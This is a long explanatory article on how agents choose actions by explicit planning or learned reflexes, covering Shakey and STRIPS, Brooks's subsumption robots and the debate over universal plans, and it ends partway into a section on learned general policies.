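# Explicit planning, learned reflexes and override layers in general-purpose agents

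## Plans, policies and reflexes: what the words mean

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions that affect them. Delivery robots, chess programs and language models that operate a web browser are all agents. An agent can choose its next action in two broad ways. It can work out where several courses of action would lead and take the most promising, or it can apply a rule, written by an engineer or learned in training, that goes directly from the situation to an action. Most agents in use do some of both, and researchers have disagreed for decades about how much to rely on each. The choice also matters for safety because it affects how well people can predict what an agent will do, stop it, or give it a different task.

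### Policies, world models and planning

Both methods fit one piece of notation. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, defines a policy as a mapping from the agent's history and task to a probability for each action:

π(a | h, g)

Here a is an action, g is the goal or task, and h is the record of observations and actions so far, h = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ). A policy is deterministic if it gives all the probability to one action. The history matters because most agents see only part of their surroundings. A robot that has turned away from a door, for example, needs a record that the door was there. If the agent knows how its environment works and can see the whole state, it can use the current state instead of the history.

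The notation doesn't specify how the agent computes the probabilities. A program that searches for an hour before each move has a policy in this sense, just as a lookup table does. So the useful contrast is between ways of computing an action. A reflex is a fast response that the agent computes without comparing possible futures. It can be built in or learned, and it need not be simple. A large neural network that turns a camera image into a steering angle in one pass is a reflex if nothing inside it compares futures.

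A world model is the part of an agent that predicts the results of its actions. Formally, it gives p(s′ | s, a), the probability of the next state s′ given the current state s and the action a. Zhu uses the term more broadly, for any learned representation of an environment that supports understanding, prediction or decision-making, and notes that other researchers also apply it to video generators and simulators. The first definition suits a discussion of planning better, and it also covers hand-written models.

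Planning is choosing an action by forming possible courses of action, predicting their consequences and comparing them. Planning is explicit when a designed procedure does this with a world model.

### One problem, three actions

The oldest form of explicit planning in robotics is symbolic. The world model is a list of statements. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which change the list.

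Suppose a robot is in room R1 and a box is in room R2. A closed door, D, connects the two rooms. The goal is to have the box in R1. The robot has three available actions. The letters in brackets stand for the box, door and rooms that the planner fills in.

| Action | Preconditions | Statements to delete | Statements to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| open(d, x, y) | robot in x; d connects x and y; d closed | d closed | d open |
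| go(d, x, y) | robot in x; d connects x and y; d open | robot in x | robot in y |
| push(b, d, x, y) | robot in x; b in x; d connects x and y; d open | robot in x; b in x | robot in y; b in y |

The planner works back from the goal. "Box in R1" is not on the list, so it looks for an action that would add it, and finds push(box, D, R2, R1). Two preconditions of that action already hold: the box is in R2 and the door connects the rooms. Two do not, because the robot is in the wrong room and the door is closed. Going through the door would put the robot in R2, but that also requires an open door. Opening the door has no unmet preconditions, so the chain ends there and the planner can read it forwards:

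1. open(D, R1, R2)
2. go(D, R1, R2)
3. push(box, D, R2, R1)

If an action's preconditions hold in the current list of statements S, the action produces a new list, S′ = (S − deletions) + additions. Everything the action does not name stays as it was. This convention answers the frame problem in logic, which is the difficulty of stating what an action leaves unchanged. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, contrast it with an earlier program by Cordell Green, which needed special axioms to establish, for example, that objects stay where they are when the robot moves.

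In a larger building, several actions might work at a given point, and the search then branches into a tree of alternatives. The example is based on one in *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) that has two actions and no closed door.

### Shakey and the sense-plan-act cycle

STRIPS (Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver) was the planner for Shakey, a robot that the institute, now SRI International, developed from 1966 to 1972. The Computer History Museum describes Shakey as the first mobile robot to reason about its actions. It was a rack of electronics on wheels with a television camera, a range finder and touch sensors, and a radio link connected it to a large computer. Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017) recall in *Shakey* that the robot had no arm. It could therefore push boxes but not perform the door-opening step above.

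Roboticists call the scheme behind Shakey the sense-plan-act cycle. The robot takes in sensor data and updates its world model, the planner searches that model for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, and the robot carries the sequence out. The robot did not move while STRIPS searched by applying descriptions of actions to descriptions of the world. For one set of experiments, the initial model held 170 statements, and Nilsson calls it quite large compared with those of earlier automatic problem solvers. The setting made the robot's task easier, with plain painted blocks, even lighting and dark skirting boards that the camera could pick out. Even so, Moravec (1998) writes in *Shakey the robot* that on a very good day it could form and execute plans "over a period of hours".

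A plan of this sort is only as reliable as the descriptions it is based on. If a door jams or a box slips, a correctly deduced plan produces the wrong result. Shakey's builders dealt with this problem both above and below the planner.

PLANEX sat above STRIPS and supervised execution. After each action, it checked which steps in the plan could run in the current state of the world, and ran the one nearest the goal. It could therefore repeat an earlier step after a mishap, or skip a step that had become unnecessary by chance. If no part of the plan applied any longer, it returned control to STRIPS.

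STRIPS relied on ready-made lower-level routines that Nilsson likens to "instinctive abilities". The one for going through a door was a short table of conditions and actions. The program scanned the conditions from the top, carried out the action beside the first true one, and started again. The robot drove through an open door if it was in front of one, lined itself up if it was near one, and took a picture if it was near a door whose state was unknown. If the door was closed, the routine reported failure. Kuipers and colleagues credit these persistent tables, together with PLANEX, with making plan execution robust in a physical setting. The robot that became the emblem of central planning thus already depended on reflexes, even though critics of planning, most notably the roboticist Rodney Brooks, set the two approaches against each other.

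### Three contrasts that come apart

People often use "planning" to mean something symbolic, slow and programmed, and "reflex" to mean something learned, fast and emergent. These three contrasts are separate, and an agent can fall on either side of each.

The terms "symbolic" and "learned" describe the form and origin of an agent's knowledge, not whether it plans. Shakey's door routine was symbolic and written by hand, but it chose a row of the table without comparing possible futures. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, learned its model of the environment from experience, and no one wrote out preconditions or effects for it. It uses that model to run Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible action sequences and concentrates on the promising branches. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) gives MuZero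 as a standard example of a planner.

An agent's speed depends on how much computation each choice takes and how fast the hardware is. Reflexes are fast by definition, but planning can be fast too. A modern controller can solve a small planning problem from scratch at every time step, whereas Shakey took hours to deal with a few rooms.

The remaining contrast is between planning procedures that engineers wrote and those that training produced. Engineers wrote STRIPS and MuZero's search, although not the model that MuZero searches. Training might also produce implicit planning, in which a network carries out something like a search in its internal activity even though nobody programmed a planner into it.

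A trained network may plan, just as a symbolic planner does. If the network beats the symbolic planner at some task, the result is evidence against using hand-written symbols for that task, but it is evidence against planning only if the network does not plan.

### Planning at the moment of choice and planning in advance

An agent can also plan at different times. Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe decision-time planning as computing a single action for the current state. The agent runs its model forward from that state, estimates how good the outcomes are, acts, and usually discards the estimates. In background planning, the agent uses simulated experience from the model to improve a stored estimate of how good each action is in each state, which it looks up when it needs to act. *Brain-Inspired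 Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes nearly the same distinction, between using a model to improve behaviour during interaction with the real environment and using it to improve the agent outside that interaction. It lists MuZero and PlaNet, another agent with a learned model, as decision-time planners.

Zhu compares two methods from control engineering, the linear quadratic regulator and model predictive control. The regulator applies to a machine whose next state depends linearly on its present state s and the control action a, with an objective that penalises the squares of the error and the control effort. An engineer who knows these dynamics can do the planning before the machine starts by computing a set of gains K. The controller then only has to calculate a = −Ks at each step. Model predictive control also uses knowledge of the dynamics, but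 it solves an optimisation problem over the next several steps while the machine runs, executes only the first action of the solution, and solves the problem again with fresh information. If the engineer changes the objective, the predictive controller can use the new one at its next step, but the regulator needs new gains.

Alver and Precup describe both kinds of planning with one formula, f(m, π) = π′, in which the planning procedure f takes a model m and a policy π and returns a policy π′ that is better according to m, though not necessarily in the real environment. They call a model performance-contrasting if it ranks policies the wrong way round, so that of two policies, the one that does at least as well in the model does no better in the real environment. With such a model, more planning can make an agent worse, regardless of when the planning takes place.

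Many agents combine the two. A program may search a few moves ahead and then use stored estimates for the positions where the search stops. Alver and Precup count any agent that plans while acting as a decision-time planner, even if it did part of the work earlier.

### Four hard cases

Bush and colleagues offer a test of planning for agents that have no explicit world model, and it also works for other systems. The agent must form plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions, and evaluate them by predicting their consequences. The plans must also influence what the agent does.

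A thermostat switches the heating on when the room is colder than the set temperature and off when the room is warm enough. It has a policy, with the thermometer reading as history and the set temperature as goal. It forms no plans, so it fails the test and counts as a built-in reflex. On the narrower definition it also has no world model, because nothing in it yields a prediction, though it could be said to embody the knowledge that heating warms rooms, and Zhu allows that even a policy can be seen as containing a model implicitly. A heating controller that forecasts the room's temperature under several schedules and picks the cheapest adequate one does plan, even if on most evenings it switches the boiler at the same moments as a thermostat would.

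A program that played chess from a table of the best move for every position would be acting by reflex, however well it played, because it would only look up the position and make the listed move. No such table exists for the full game. If a program filled one in by searching through the consequences of moves, that would be background planning carried to its limit, with nothing left to compute during play. Against ordinary opponents, the table and a perfect searcher could play the same games, and a spectator could tell them apart only by the time they took. If someone changed the goal, for instance to losing as quickly as possible, the searcher could start on the new goal immediately, while the table would list moves only for the old one.

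**A network that computes look-ahead in its activations.** Testing whether a network plans internally requires examining its activations. The criteria are whether the activations represent future actions, whether the network revises those actions when they would lead to trouble, and whether altering the representations changes its behaviour. Skilled play is not sufficient evidence, because a network that has learned many rules of thumb may produce the same moves, and the program code contains no explicit planner. Bush and colleagues conclude that one network trained on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban meets all three criteria. If they are right, it is an implicit planner, and it plans at decision time although its designers gave it no explicit world model.

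**Language models can write out steps before they answer.** A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far, so it is a policy whose actions are tokens. Any intermediate steps it writes become part of the text on which later tokens depend, and the steps together can achieve more than any one of them. Whether this is planning depends on the text. A worked sum is reasoning, but it contains no alternative courses of action. If the model describes two ways to fix a program, notes that one would break something else and switches to the other, the text appears to meet the first two conditions for planning. Bush and colleagues mention this kind of self-correction in DeepSeek-R1, a model whose reasoning ability comes mainly from reinforcement learning (training by reward). The condition that the plan must influence the action is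 harder to check, because a written step may have had little effect on the answer.

The safest term for such a model is therefore "deliberator", which covers any part of an agent that plans or reasons before acting. The model becomes an explicit planner only if someone adds a procedure that generates and compares options.

### What is in dispute

Whether explicit planning is overvalued is an open question. Search takes time and computation, and every error in the world model carries over into the plan. A stored policy avoids the delay, and some networks may have learned to plan without a separate planner. However, an explicit planner can take on a new goal without retraining, and a person can read a plan such as the three steps above and reject it before the robot moves.

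The other question is what happens when another part of the agent can overrule its deliberation. An override lets a person or one part of a system block, change or replace an action that another part has chosen. Examples include a stop button, a filter on commands and a simple controller that takes over near a limit. An override can prevent harm that the planner failed to foresee, but it can also interrupt a sound plan halfway or act on worse information than the planner had. Both questions concern the agent's abilities and its controllability, which is how reliably people can predict, stop and redirect it.

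## Brooks's argument against central plans, and the replies

In the mid-1980s, most AI researchers still favoured the sense-plan-act scheme behind Shakey. Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, recalls the burst of interest that Rodney Brooks set off with a different design. Brooks, who worked at the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, built robots with no central planner and drew a general claim about intelligence from them. He set it out in *Intelligence without Representation*, an essay that he wrote in 1987 and published in 1991. The argument has four steps:

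1. Simple intelligent behaviour works better when a robot keeps consulting its sensors than when it consults a stored model of the world.
2. Evolution spent most of its time on sensing and moving, so these are the hard part of intelligence.
3. Reasoning is fairly simple once an animal can sense and move.
4. Representation is therefore the wrong unit from which to build the bulk of an intelligent system.

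If most of an intelligent system should have no world model, most of it cannot plan either.

### Allen's three layers

Brooks divided up his robots' controllers differently from Shakey's. A sense-plan-act robot can do nothing until every stage of the cycle exists. In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, Brooks (1986) divides the controller by behaviour and lists eight levels of competence. Level 0 is avoiding contact with objects, level 1 is wandering and level 2 is exploring. Building maps and planning routes comes at level 3, and making plans that change the world comes at level 6. The engineer builds a complete controller for level 0, debugs it, never alters it, and adds the next layer on top. Every layer connects sensing to action, and all the layers run at once. Brooks called this the subsumption architecture because a higher layer can take over (subsume) a lower one's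 role.

Allen was the first robot of this kind. It had twelve sonar range finders, which it read once a second. The lowest layer treated each sonar return as a force pushing the robot away, with a strength that fell with the square of the distance. If obstacle i lies at distance dᵢ in direction uᵢ, the total force is

F = −k (u₁/d₁² + u₂/d₂² + …)

where k is a constant. Suppose that there is a wall one metre ahead and a chair two metres to the left. With k = 1, the wall pushes the robot backwards with strength 1 and the chair pushes it to the right with strength 1/4. The sum points almost straight back, about 14 degrees to the right. If the force was strong enough, Allen moved in that direction. It would sit in the middle of a room until someone came near and then scurry away. A separate reflex sent a halt signal when something was directly in front of the robot and it was moving forward.

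The second layer made Allen wander. About every ten seconds it generated a random heading and added it to the repulsive force, and the sum replaced the lowest layer's direction. The third layer used the sonars to look for distant places and steered Allen toward one of them. Its heading replaced the random one, but the repulsive force still applied, so the robot swerved around obstacles. Because Allen might not have followed the heading exactly, the third layer estimated the robot's movement from its wheels and sent corrections to the layers below (Brooks, 1990, *Elephants Don't Play Chess*).

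### Suppression, inhibition and lost messages

Each layer is a network of finite state machines, simple devices that are always in one of a fixed number of states. A machine's state determines how it responds to the next message. The machines share no memory and communicate only by short messages along wires. A higher layer intervenes by attaching its own wire to one of the lower layer's wires.

Inhibition acts on a machine's output, and any messages the machine sends while it lasts are lost. Suppression replaces the messages arriving at a machine's input with others, which the machine treats as if they had come from the usual source. In the 1990 version both effects last for two clock ticks, or about 0.08 seconds on most of the robots, so a higher layer has to keep sending messages to stay in control. If it fails or takes too long, the lower layer's own messages get through again almost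 at once. An earlier version used long fixed periods for each intervention.

Subsumption is a system of overrides. The more capable layer overrides the simpler one's choice of where to go, but Allen's halt reflex keeps working unchanged whatever the upper layers command. This gives the robot a useful minimum of safe behaviour, because a fault in the exploring layer does not disable collision avoidance.

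Brooks's design does not guarantee that the robot will stop when it should. A receiving machine sends no acknowledgement, and a new message can overwrite one that the machine has not yet read. Brooks writes that messages get lost quite often. A halt message that does arrive can still have no effect if the machine that drives the robot forward is in the wrong state. These failures are tolerable in a slow laboratory robot that will take another sonar reading within a second, but they would not be in a system that could do serious harm by missing one stop signal.

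### Did the robots do without plans?

Allen's third layer contains a module named pathplan, but the name alone is weak evidence that the design contradicts Brooks's argument against central plans. In Brooks's 1986 program listing, the module that avoids obstacles also has a state called "plan", in which it only combines a force with a heading.

The third layer selects a destination and corrects the robot's course when avoidance pushes it aside, so it must store something that the sensors do not currently show. Brooks acknowledged this in *Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991), where he describes the layer as non-reactive. But in his accounts, the layer does not compare several sequences of moves by their predicted results, which the test from Bush and colleagues requires, so Allen's use of feedback to pursue a goal does not count as planning.

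Herbert, a later robot by Jon Connell, is better evidence for what a robot can do without plans. It wandered through offices, picked up soda cans and brought them back to its starting point. It stored nothing for longer than three seconds, and its behaviours exchanged no internal messages. Once the can-finding behaviour had lined the robot up with a can, the wheels stopped, and the arm's behaviours, which monitored the wheels, started moving the arm. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, so a person could hand Herbert a can and the robot would carry on as if it had found the can itself. Herbert picked up cans more than a hundred times, though Brooks reports only one complete run of the task.

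Herbert found its way home by following rules such as turning left after going through a door southbound, and it switched to a different set of rules when its fingers were holding something. It didn't plan paths or build maps, though observers thought it did both. Connell had done the planning in advance by working out which rules would lead the robot back, much as the linear quadratic regulator's planning is finished before the machine starts.

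Maja Mataric took the opposite course and gave Toto, a subsumption robot, a map. Toto followed walls and recorded landmarks as nodes in a network, with links between neighbouring places. Each node was a small group of finite state machines. To send Toto to a landmark, a higher layer excited that landmark's node. The excitation spread from node to node, adding up the length of the route, until it reached the node for the robot's current position. If one route to the goal was nine metres long and another was thirteen, the excitation that came by the nine-metre route determined which way Toto turned. At the next landmark, the new node gave the next direction.

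Toto compares routes in a model before it moves, using a procedure Mataric designed. This is explicit planning by the definition used for Shakey and MuZero. Unlike in STRIPS, no single component holds the map, and the result is a direction at each place instead of a list of steps. Brooks accepts that such systems make plans and predictions and have goals, although he distinguishes their plans from traditional ones. By 1991, then, he objected to a central planner working on symbols but no longer to robots having plans.

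Within limits, these robots support the claim that the world can serve as its own model. Brooks compares Allen with the Cart, a Stanford robot that built a model of its surroundings as it moved. He says Allen performed better on comparable tasks with much less computation, even allowing for their different sensors. He makes no such comparison with Shakey, which did different kinds of tasks.

He also reports that Shakey, the Cart and a French robot called Hilare spent most of their computing time on perception and building world models, and relatively little on planning and acting. The robots' slowness is therefore evidence against building detailed models with the cameras and computers of the time. It is much weaker evidence on whether comparing possible futures is worthwhile once a model exists. Sensing can also give out-of-date information, since Allen's readings could be a second old even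 though the world itself, as Brooks says, is always current. Sensing was still good enough for avoiding passers-by and collecting cans, but Toto needed its map to reach a place that was out of sight.

### Evolution as a measure of difficulty

Brooks bases the second and third steps of his argument on a timeline. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, he dates the first single cells to 3.5 billion years ago, vertebrates to 550 million, insects to 450 million and humans in roughly their present form to 2.5 million. He dates writing to less than 5,000 years ago. He infers that language, expert knowledge and reason came easily once animals could move around in a changing world and sense it well enough to survive.

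The dates do not fit Brooks's inference well. Life began about three and a half billion years ago, and almost three billion years passed before the first fish appeared, so evolution can't have spent all that time perfecting eyes and limbs. How long a trait took to evolve is also an uncertain guide to its difficulty. A trait may take a long time to evolve because it is intricate, because an earlier step was missing, or because few animals would have gained from it.

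Brooks himself considers another reading of the timeline, that progress sped up because symbols were the key invention. If so, researchers could skip the early stages and start with symbols. He replies that robots built around symbols perform worse than robots built up from sensing and movement. That is a reason to connect a robot's symbols properly to its sensors, but it does not show that reasoning is easy to add afterwards. None of his robots had gone on to acquire language or expert knowledge.

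Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, attributes the rapid spread of higher skills to culture. People pass on knowledge through language much faster than through genes, and a person who learns a rule from someone else does not have to discover it. This explanation does not require reasoning to be simple, because skills can spread quickly however hard each one was to acquire in the first place.

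Language models provide evidence that neither writer had. A model such as DeepSeek-R1 acquired its reasoning through training on text and rewards, without first learning to move through a room. This counts against any claim that each reasoning system must repeat the stages of animal evolution. It is weaker evidence against Brooks's view that meaning depends on contact with the world, because people with bodies wrote much of the text. It also fits Kirsh's account, since a language model's training data are a record of human culture. Brooks was right that sensing and moving are hard to engineer, but the evolutionary timeline cannot establish that reasoning is simple.

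### Where reacting is enough

Brooks found support for his view in work by the AI researchers Agre and Chapman. By his account, they held that most of what people do each day is routine activity rather than problem-solving or planning, and that it takes place in a changing but fairly benign world. Their game-playing program Pengi represented a bee by its relation to the player, as "the bee that is chasing me now", rather than by a name such as "Bee-27". Pengi's response could therefore stay the same if one bee replaced another.

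Kirsh agrees that a great deal of activity works like this, and asks which tasks allow it. His example is a jigsaw puzzle. The player can see from the shapes on the table whether a piece fits, and a correct placement never spoils a later one, so the player has to look carefully but need not think ahead. Kirsh concludes that reacting is enough when an agent can perceive enough from its own position to choose an action, and when no action has bad later effects that can't be reversed. In such a benign world, a robot that makes a poor move can carry on from where it is or go back.

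He lists five classes of activity that fail this test:

- activities that involve other agents, whose behaviour one often has to predict;
- responses to things beyond the reach of the senses, such as precautions against a future danger;
- activities that require an objective view of a situation, such as following a new recipe or taking advice;
- problem-solving, such as working out how many sheets of paper a parcel needs;
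- creative activities that no stimulus prompts, including much of language and music.

Everyday tasks such as making tea for guests mix reacting closely with thinking ahead. Pouring and stirring can run on perception alone, but first someone has to know how many people are coming and make sure there are enough cups, water, tea and biscuits. Loading the tray depends on what still has to go on it, how well things stack, and how steady the load must be on the way to the parlour. A reflex that places each cup in the nearest free space could leave no room for the teapot.

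Brooks's answer to cases like this was that the puzzle-like situations in which reasoning seems necessary tend not to come up when a robot works in the physical world. That may be true of corridors and soda cans, but the tea-tray task is physical too. Herbert's return rules suggest a better defence, which is that a designer can prepare the reflexes for the task. Kirsh allows for this when he says that an agent facing such a task must either be tuned to the future beforehand or use memory, reasoning or advice. Tuning works when the designer can foresee the cases, but it works less well for a household robot that has to serve varying numbers of guests on different trays.

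Kirsh's argument does not show that all five classes need explicit planning. It concerns concepts, which he defines as representations that an agent can combine and apply to things it cannot see. He says that many uses of concepts, such as remembering a similar case or taking advice, involve no detailed world model. Predicting an opponent or packing a tray requires some comparison of possible futures, but playing music might not. Several of his arguments also rely on the difficulty of seeing how a robot could manage without concepts, so they weaken when someone finds a way. The next section examines a recent theorem about general agents and world models, which is an attempt to replace this kind of intuition with a proof.

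His remarks on advice are relevant to controllability. People usually give instructions in terms of shared objects and places, while a reactive robot responds to features defined by its own position. A robot that registers only what is in front of it now can't follow an instruction to leave the box by the window until Friday, because it has no representation of that box or of Friday. Kirsh makes a similar point about grasping. A hand controller that relies on a streak of red and a shiny circular surface may pick up cola cans well but be useless for coffee cups, even though its owner would consider the two tasks nearly the same.

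### Planning in a world made of software

In *Intelligence without Robots*, Etzioni (1993) accepts Brooks's demand that researchers build complete agents and test them in real environments, but denies that the agents have to be robots. An operating system or a database is also a real environment, and a software agent, or softbot, can work in it at far lower cost. He argues that working with robots shifts researchers' attention to the mechanics of seeing and moving and away from central questions of AI.

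The Internet Softbot, which Etzioni and Weld (1994) describe in *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet*, shows what Etzioni had in mind. It used a Unix command shell and the World Wide Web. Among other things, it could send mail and transfer and manipulate files, and its "sensors" were search services such as Archie and Gopher. Perception had taken up most of Shakey's computing time, but it was much less of a burden for the Softbot because the information already arrived as text.

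Work on an earlier Unix softbot at the University of Washington led Etzioni to study planning with incomplete information and the interleaving of planning with execution. An agent that needs a file but does not know which machine holds it has to plan how to find out, then plan again using what it learns. Looking for the file takes little effort and is safe, but deleting the wrong one may be impossible to undo, so a single command can take the agent out of the benign world that Kirsh describes. Etzioni's case undermines the inference that agents in real environments can do without planning. It does not challenge Brooks's findings about moving robots, but it is more relevant than those findings to language models that operate a web browser.

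### The case against a central controller

Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, argues that Brooks's design is distinctive because no central part of the robot collects the information and decides what to do. Having a body and a situation does not distinguish Brooks's robots, because every real robot has both. Rejecting representation does not distinguish them either, because Allen's sonar returns stood for repulsive forces, Toto had a map, and Brooks later said that he had never ruled out partial models. Müller adds that the symbols inside a traditional program represent things only to the people who wrote it, since the machine would run the same way whatever they took the symbols to mean.

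This reading fits the robots better than the claim that they have no representations, though Müller wrongly says that each layer becomes active only when the layer below it is not busy. In Brooks's design the layers run in parallel, which is why suppression and inhibition are necessary.

Part of Brooks's fourth step still holds. A robot can do much of its work without a complete symbolic model under central control, as Herbert and Toto show in different ways. But Toto's success depends on a representation. Kirsh points out that what makes up "the bulk" of intelligence depends on how one counts abilities. Most activity needs no concepts if one counts every step and every grasp, but the answer changes if one counts the different tasks that people can learn.

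Müller thinks the symbols in a traditional program help programmers but are irrelevant to how the machine works. The symbols also matter to the people who oversee an agent, who can use them to check a plan in advance. Brooks acknowledges that in a subsumption robot it is sometimes hard to point to one event or place in the system as the reason for an action. Müller takes three weaknesses of the design from a textbook by Russell and Norvig: the robots do badly when they have to combine sensor data over time, their task is hard to change, and they are hard to understand when many simple machines interact.

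Interaction between layers was also the main reason it was unclear whether the approach would scale. By 1987 Brooks had run up to three layers on a physical robot and six in simulation. His group then built a six-legged robot with 12 actuators and 20 sensors that walked over rough ground, and later one with 23 actuators and more than 150 sensors. As they added layers, the interactions grew more complex, and the group introduced ways to switch whole sections of the network on and off. In 1991 Brooks wrote that nobody could yet say whether the approach would extend to arbitrarily complex systems, and that the same was true of symbolic AI. He had not managed to make a robot learn an entirely new behaviour.

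Other researchers had begun to put a symbolic planner on top of a reactive layer, an arrangement that led to the three-layer robots described in a later section. Brooks rejected this compromise because he thought the reactive part improved performance only a little and merely postponed the planner's failures. He also denied that he had privately favoured such hybrids all along. He expected his own approach to account for all of intelligence, including thought, but called whether it would an empirical question. According to Müller, by 2007 commercial robots rarely followed Brooks's design throughout, since they had layers but only the lowest one was reactive.

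Two robots from Brooks's own group, both with distributed control, suggest that an internal model makes a robot easier to redirect. To make Herbert fetch cups, an engineer would have had to redesign its detectors and perhaps its grasp. Toto could use its map to work out a route to any landmark once another layer activated the right node.

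## Whether a stored policy can replace a planner

Herbert found its way home because Jon Connell had worked out the rules for that one task in advance. In *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, Schoppers (1987) proposed working out rules for every situation a robot might meet. A planner builds this "universal plan" from STRIPS-like action descriptions before the robot starts work. The robot then only has to recognise its situation and take the action stored for it.

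Schoppers meant universal plans for unpredictable settings. In his example, a robot is stacking blocks while a baby sometimes knocks them down or moves them. A robot with a single sequence of steps would have to plan again after each disturbance, while a robot with a universal plan looks up the new situation and carries on. His later paper, *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (1989), describes this as an ordinary trade of space for time. Stored reactions reduce the average time the robot needs to choose a response, but they take up memory, and the dispute that followed was about how much.

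### Counting the possible plans

The best-known objection, from Ginsberg's *Universal Planning* (1989), is based on the number of possible plans. Suppose a robot has n sensors, each sensor gives a yes-or-no reading, and every combination of readings can occur. There are then 2ⁿ situations. Even if the robot can only act or wait in each situation, there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible universal plans. Three sensors give 8 situations and 256 plans. Twenty sensors give about a million situations, and the number of plans has more than 300,000 digits.

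Ginsberg compares this with the number of circuits that could store a plan. A circuit here is a network of gates, each of which combines two yes-or-no signals into one. There are 16 types of gate, and each input can come from any gate or sensor, so for a single yes-or-no decision there are at most

16^g × (g + n)^(2g + 1)

circuits with g gates. With 20 sensors and 1,000 gates, that comes to about 2^24,000 circuits for 2^1,048,576 plans, so almost none of the plans fit. By the same formula, a designer who wanted enough circuits for every plan would need about 31,000 gates for 20 sensors and about 15 billion for 40. The growth is exponential, and it doesn't help to accept approximate actions, since the count already assumes only one decision.

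Ginsberg's test case was to stack nine lettered blocks so that they spell "fruitcake". The blocks have more than 9! = 362,880 arrangements, and he thought it impractical to specify an action for each unless the robot had sensors that revealed the answer. He also doubted that Schoppers's example of the blocks and the baby was as simple as Schoppers supposed. A person whose first block kept moving would eventually stop fetching it back. They might carry both blocks at once or lock the baby in the bathroom, and the right choice could depend on whose baby it was.

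His conclusion is more moderate than his argument might suggest. He accepts that an agent can store responses to all reasonably likely situations, provided it can plan again when something unlikely happens.

### Chapman's reply

In *Penguins Can Make Cake*, Chapman (1989) answered that Ginsberg's count applies to arbitrary functions, not specifically to action. By the same reasoning, vision would be impossible, because an arbitrary function of all the pixels in an image would need an exponentially large circuit. But real images have structure, as do real tasks. Ginsberg himself had noticed that the count seemed to rule out planning too, since a planning program also runs on gates. His only reply was that the world is predictable enough for people to work out what to do. Chapman pointed out that the same regularities could make a stored policy small.

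He backed this up with a program called Blockhead, which copies any stack of lettered blocks it is shown. A circuit of 152 gates makes the decisions, and a simulated visual system gives it a few markers to place on points in the scene. Blockhead puts one marker at the bottom of the stack to be copied, reads the letter there, and finds another block with the same letter. It moves any blocks on top of that one to the table, one at a time. It then adds the block to the copy, moves the first marker up by one block, and repeats until the marker is over empty space. Chapman showed it working with 45 blocks, which have about 10^56 arrangements, and reported that it acts correctly in all of them.

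The figure of 152 gates leaves out the visual system, which handles much of the task by finding blocks with a given letter. In the program, that system read the simulator's data directly instead of processing an image. Ginsberg had already complained that Nilsson solved the fruitcake problem by adding sensors designed for it, including one that reported how much of the word was complete. Chapman's visual operations are more general, and most would be useful for other tasks. The markers also give Blockhead some memory, so it is not a pure mapping from current readings to actions. But Blockhead never compares courses of action, and it solves a problem Ginsberg had offered as a hard case for stored responses.

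Chapman wrote that many tasks require people to make and use plans, but that planners needed too much computation and reactive systems were too short-sighted for a combination of the two to be useful.

### An easy domain and a hard one

Two rules are enough to solve any blocks-world problem in which the robot has to build specified towers on a table with plenty of room. A block is "in place" if it and everything beneath it are where the goal requires.

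1. If a block has nothing on top of it, is not on the table and is not in place, put it on the table.
2. If there is no such block, take the next block that the goal calls for and put it where it belongs.

The first rule takes apart any incorrectly stacked blocks, and the second builds upwards. Each block moves at most twice, so "fruitcake" takes no more than 16 moves from any starting arrangement. If a baby moves a block, the same rules apply to the new arrangement. The two rules are a universal plan of the kind Schoppers wanted, and are short enough to state in a paragraph.

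The rules do not always give the shortest solution. If block C is on A and the goal is to have C on B, they move C to the table first, although one move would be enough. When many blocks are involved, working out which ones can skip the table is hard. *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner, 2023) explains that general policies exist for the blocks world but optimal ones do not, because optimal planning there is intractable. A stored policy can therefore replace a planner in this domain only if extra moves are acceptable.

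In other domains, a compact policy probably cannot find any solution. *On the Size of Reactive Plans* (Jonsson and Bäckström, 1996) describes one that works like a panel of switches and lamps. Each switch starts in a neutral position, and the agent can move it only once, either up or down. Each lamp depends on up to three switches, and the agent can light it if at least one of them is in the position it requires. Some lamps are lit at the start, and the goal is to light the rest. Any one lamp is easy to light, but a switch setting that helps with one may permanently rule out another. Before the agent moves the first switch, it needs to know whether the other switches will still allow it to light every remaining lamp. This is a version of 3SAT, a standard hard problem in logic.

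Jonsson and Bäckström require a policy to reach the goal whenever the goal is reachable. Its size and the time it takes to choose each action may grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. They prove that if such policies existed for all panels, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. This hierarchy is a series of classes of increasingly hard problems, and complexity theorists widely believe that its levels are distinct. The difficulty doesn't come from long solutions, since the agent never has to set a switch or light a lamp more than once, or from the number of situations, since 45 blocks have an enormous number and are easy.

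A designer can avoid the problem by giving up either small size or speed. A huge table arranged as a decision tree gives a fast answer. A planner that finds the shortest solution at every step and returns only its first action is also a policy, and it takes up little space but may run for an exponentially long time. The panel's rules are short enough to write down, so an agent can easily store the world model even though it probably can't store a fast policy. Domains like this are the best theoretical reason to plan at decision time, although a planner may also take far too long on a large panel.

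*Towards Efficient Universal Planning* (Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström, 2000) describes a restricted class of problems for which random choices allow universal plans to be small, fast at each step and complete. In the worst case, this class is as hard as planning in general. The time limit applies to choosing each action, not to the number of actions. In the paper's tests, neither its randomised planner nor Graphplan, an ordinary planner, was consistently faster.

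### What learned general policies achieve

A person can find the rules for the blocks world by thinking about the problem. Researchers in generalised planning try to write programs that find such rules. They look for one policy that solves every problem in a domain, whatever the number of objects, the starting state or the goal.

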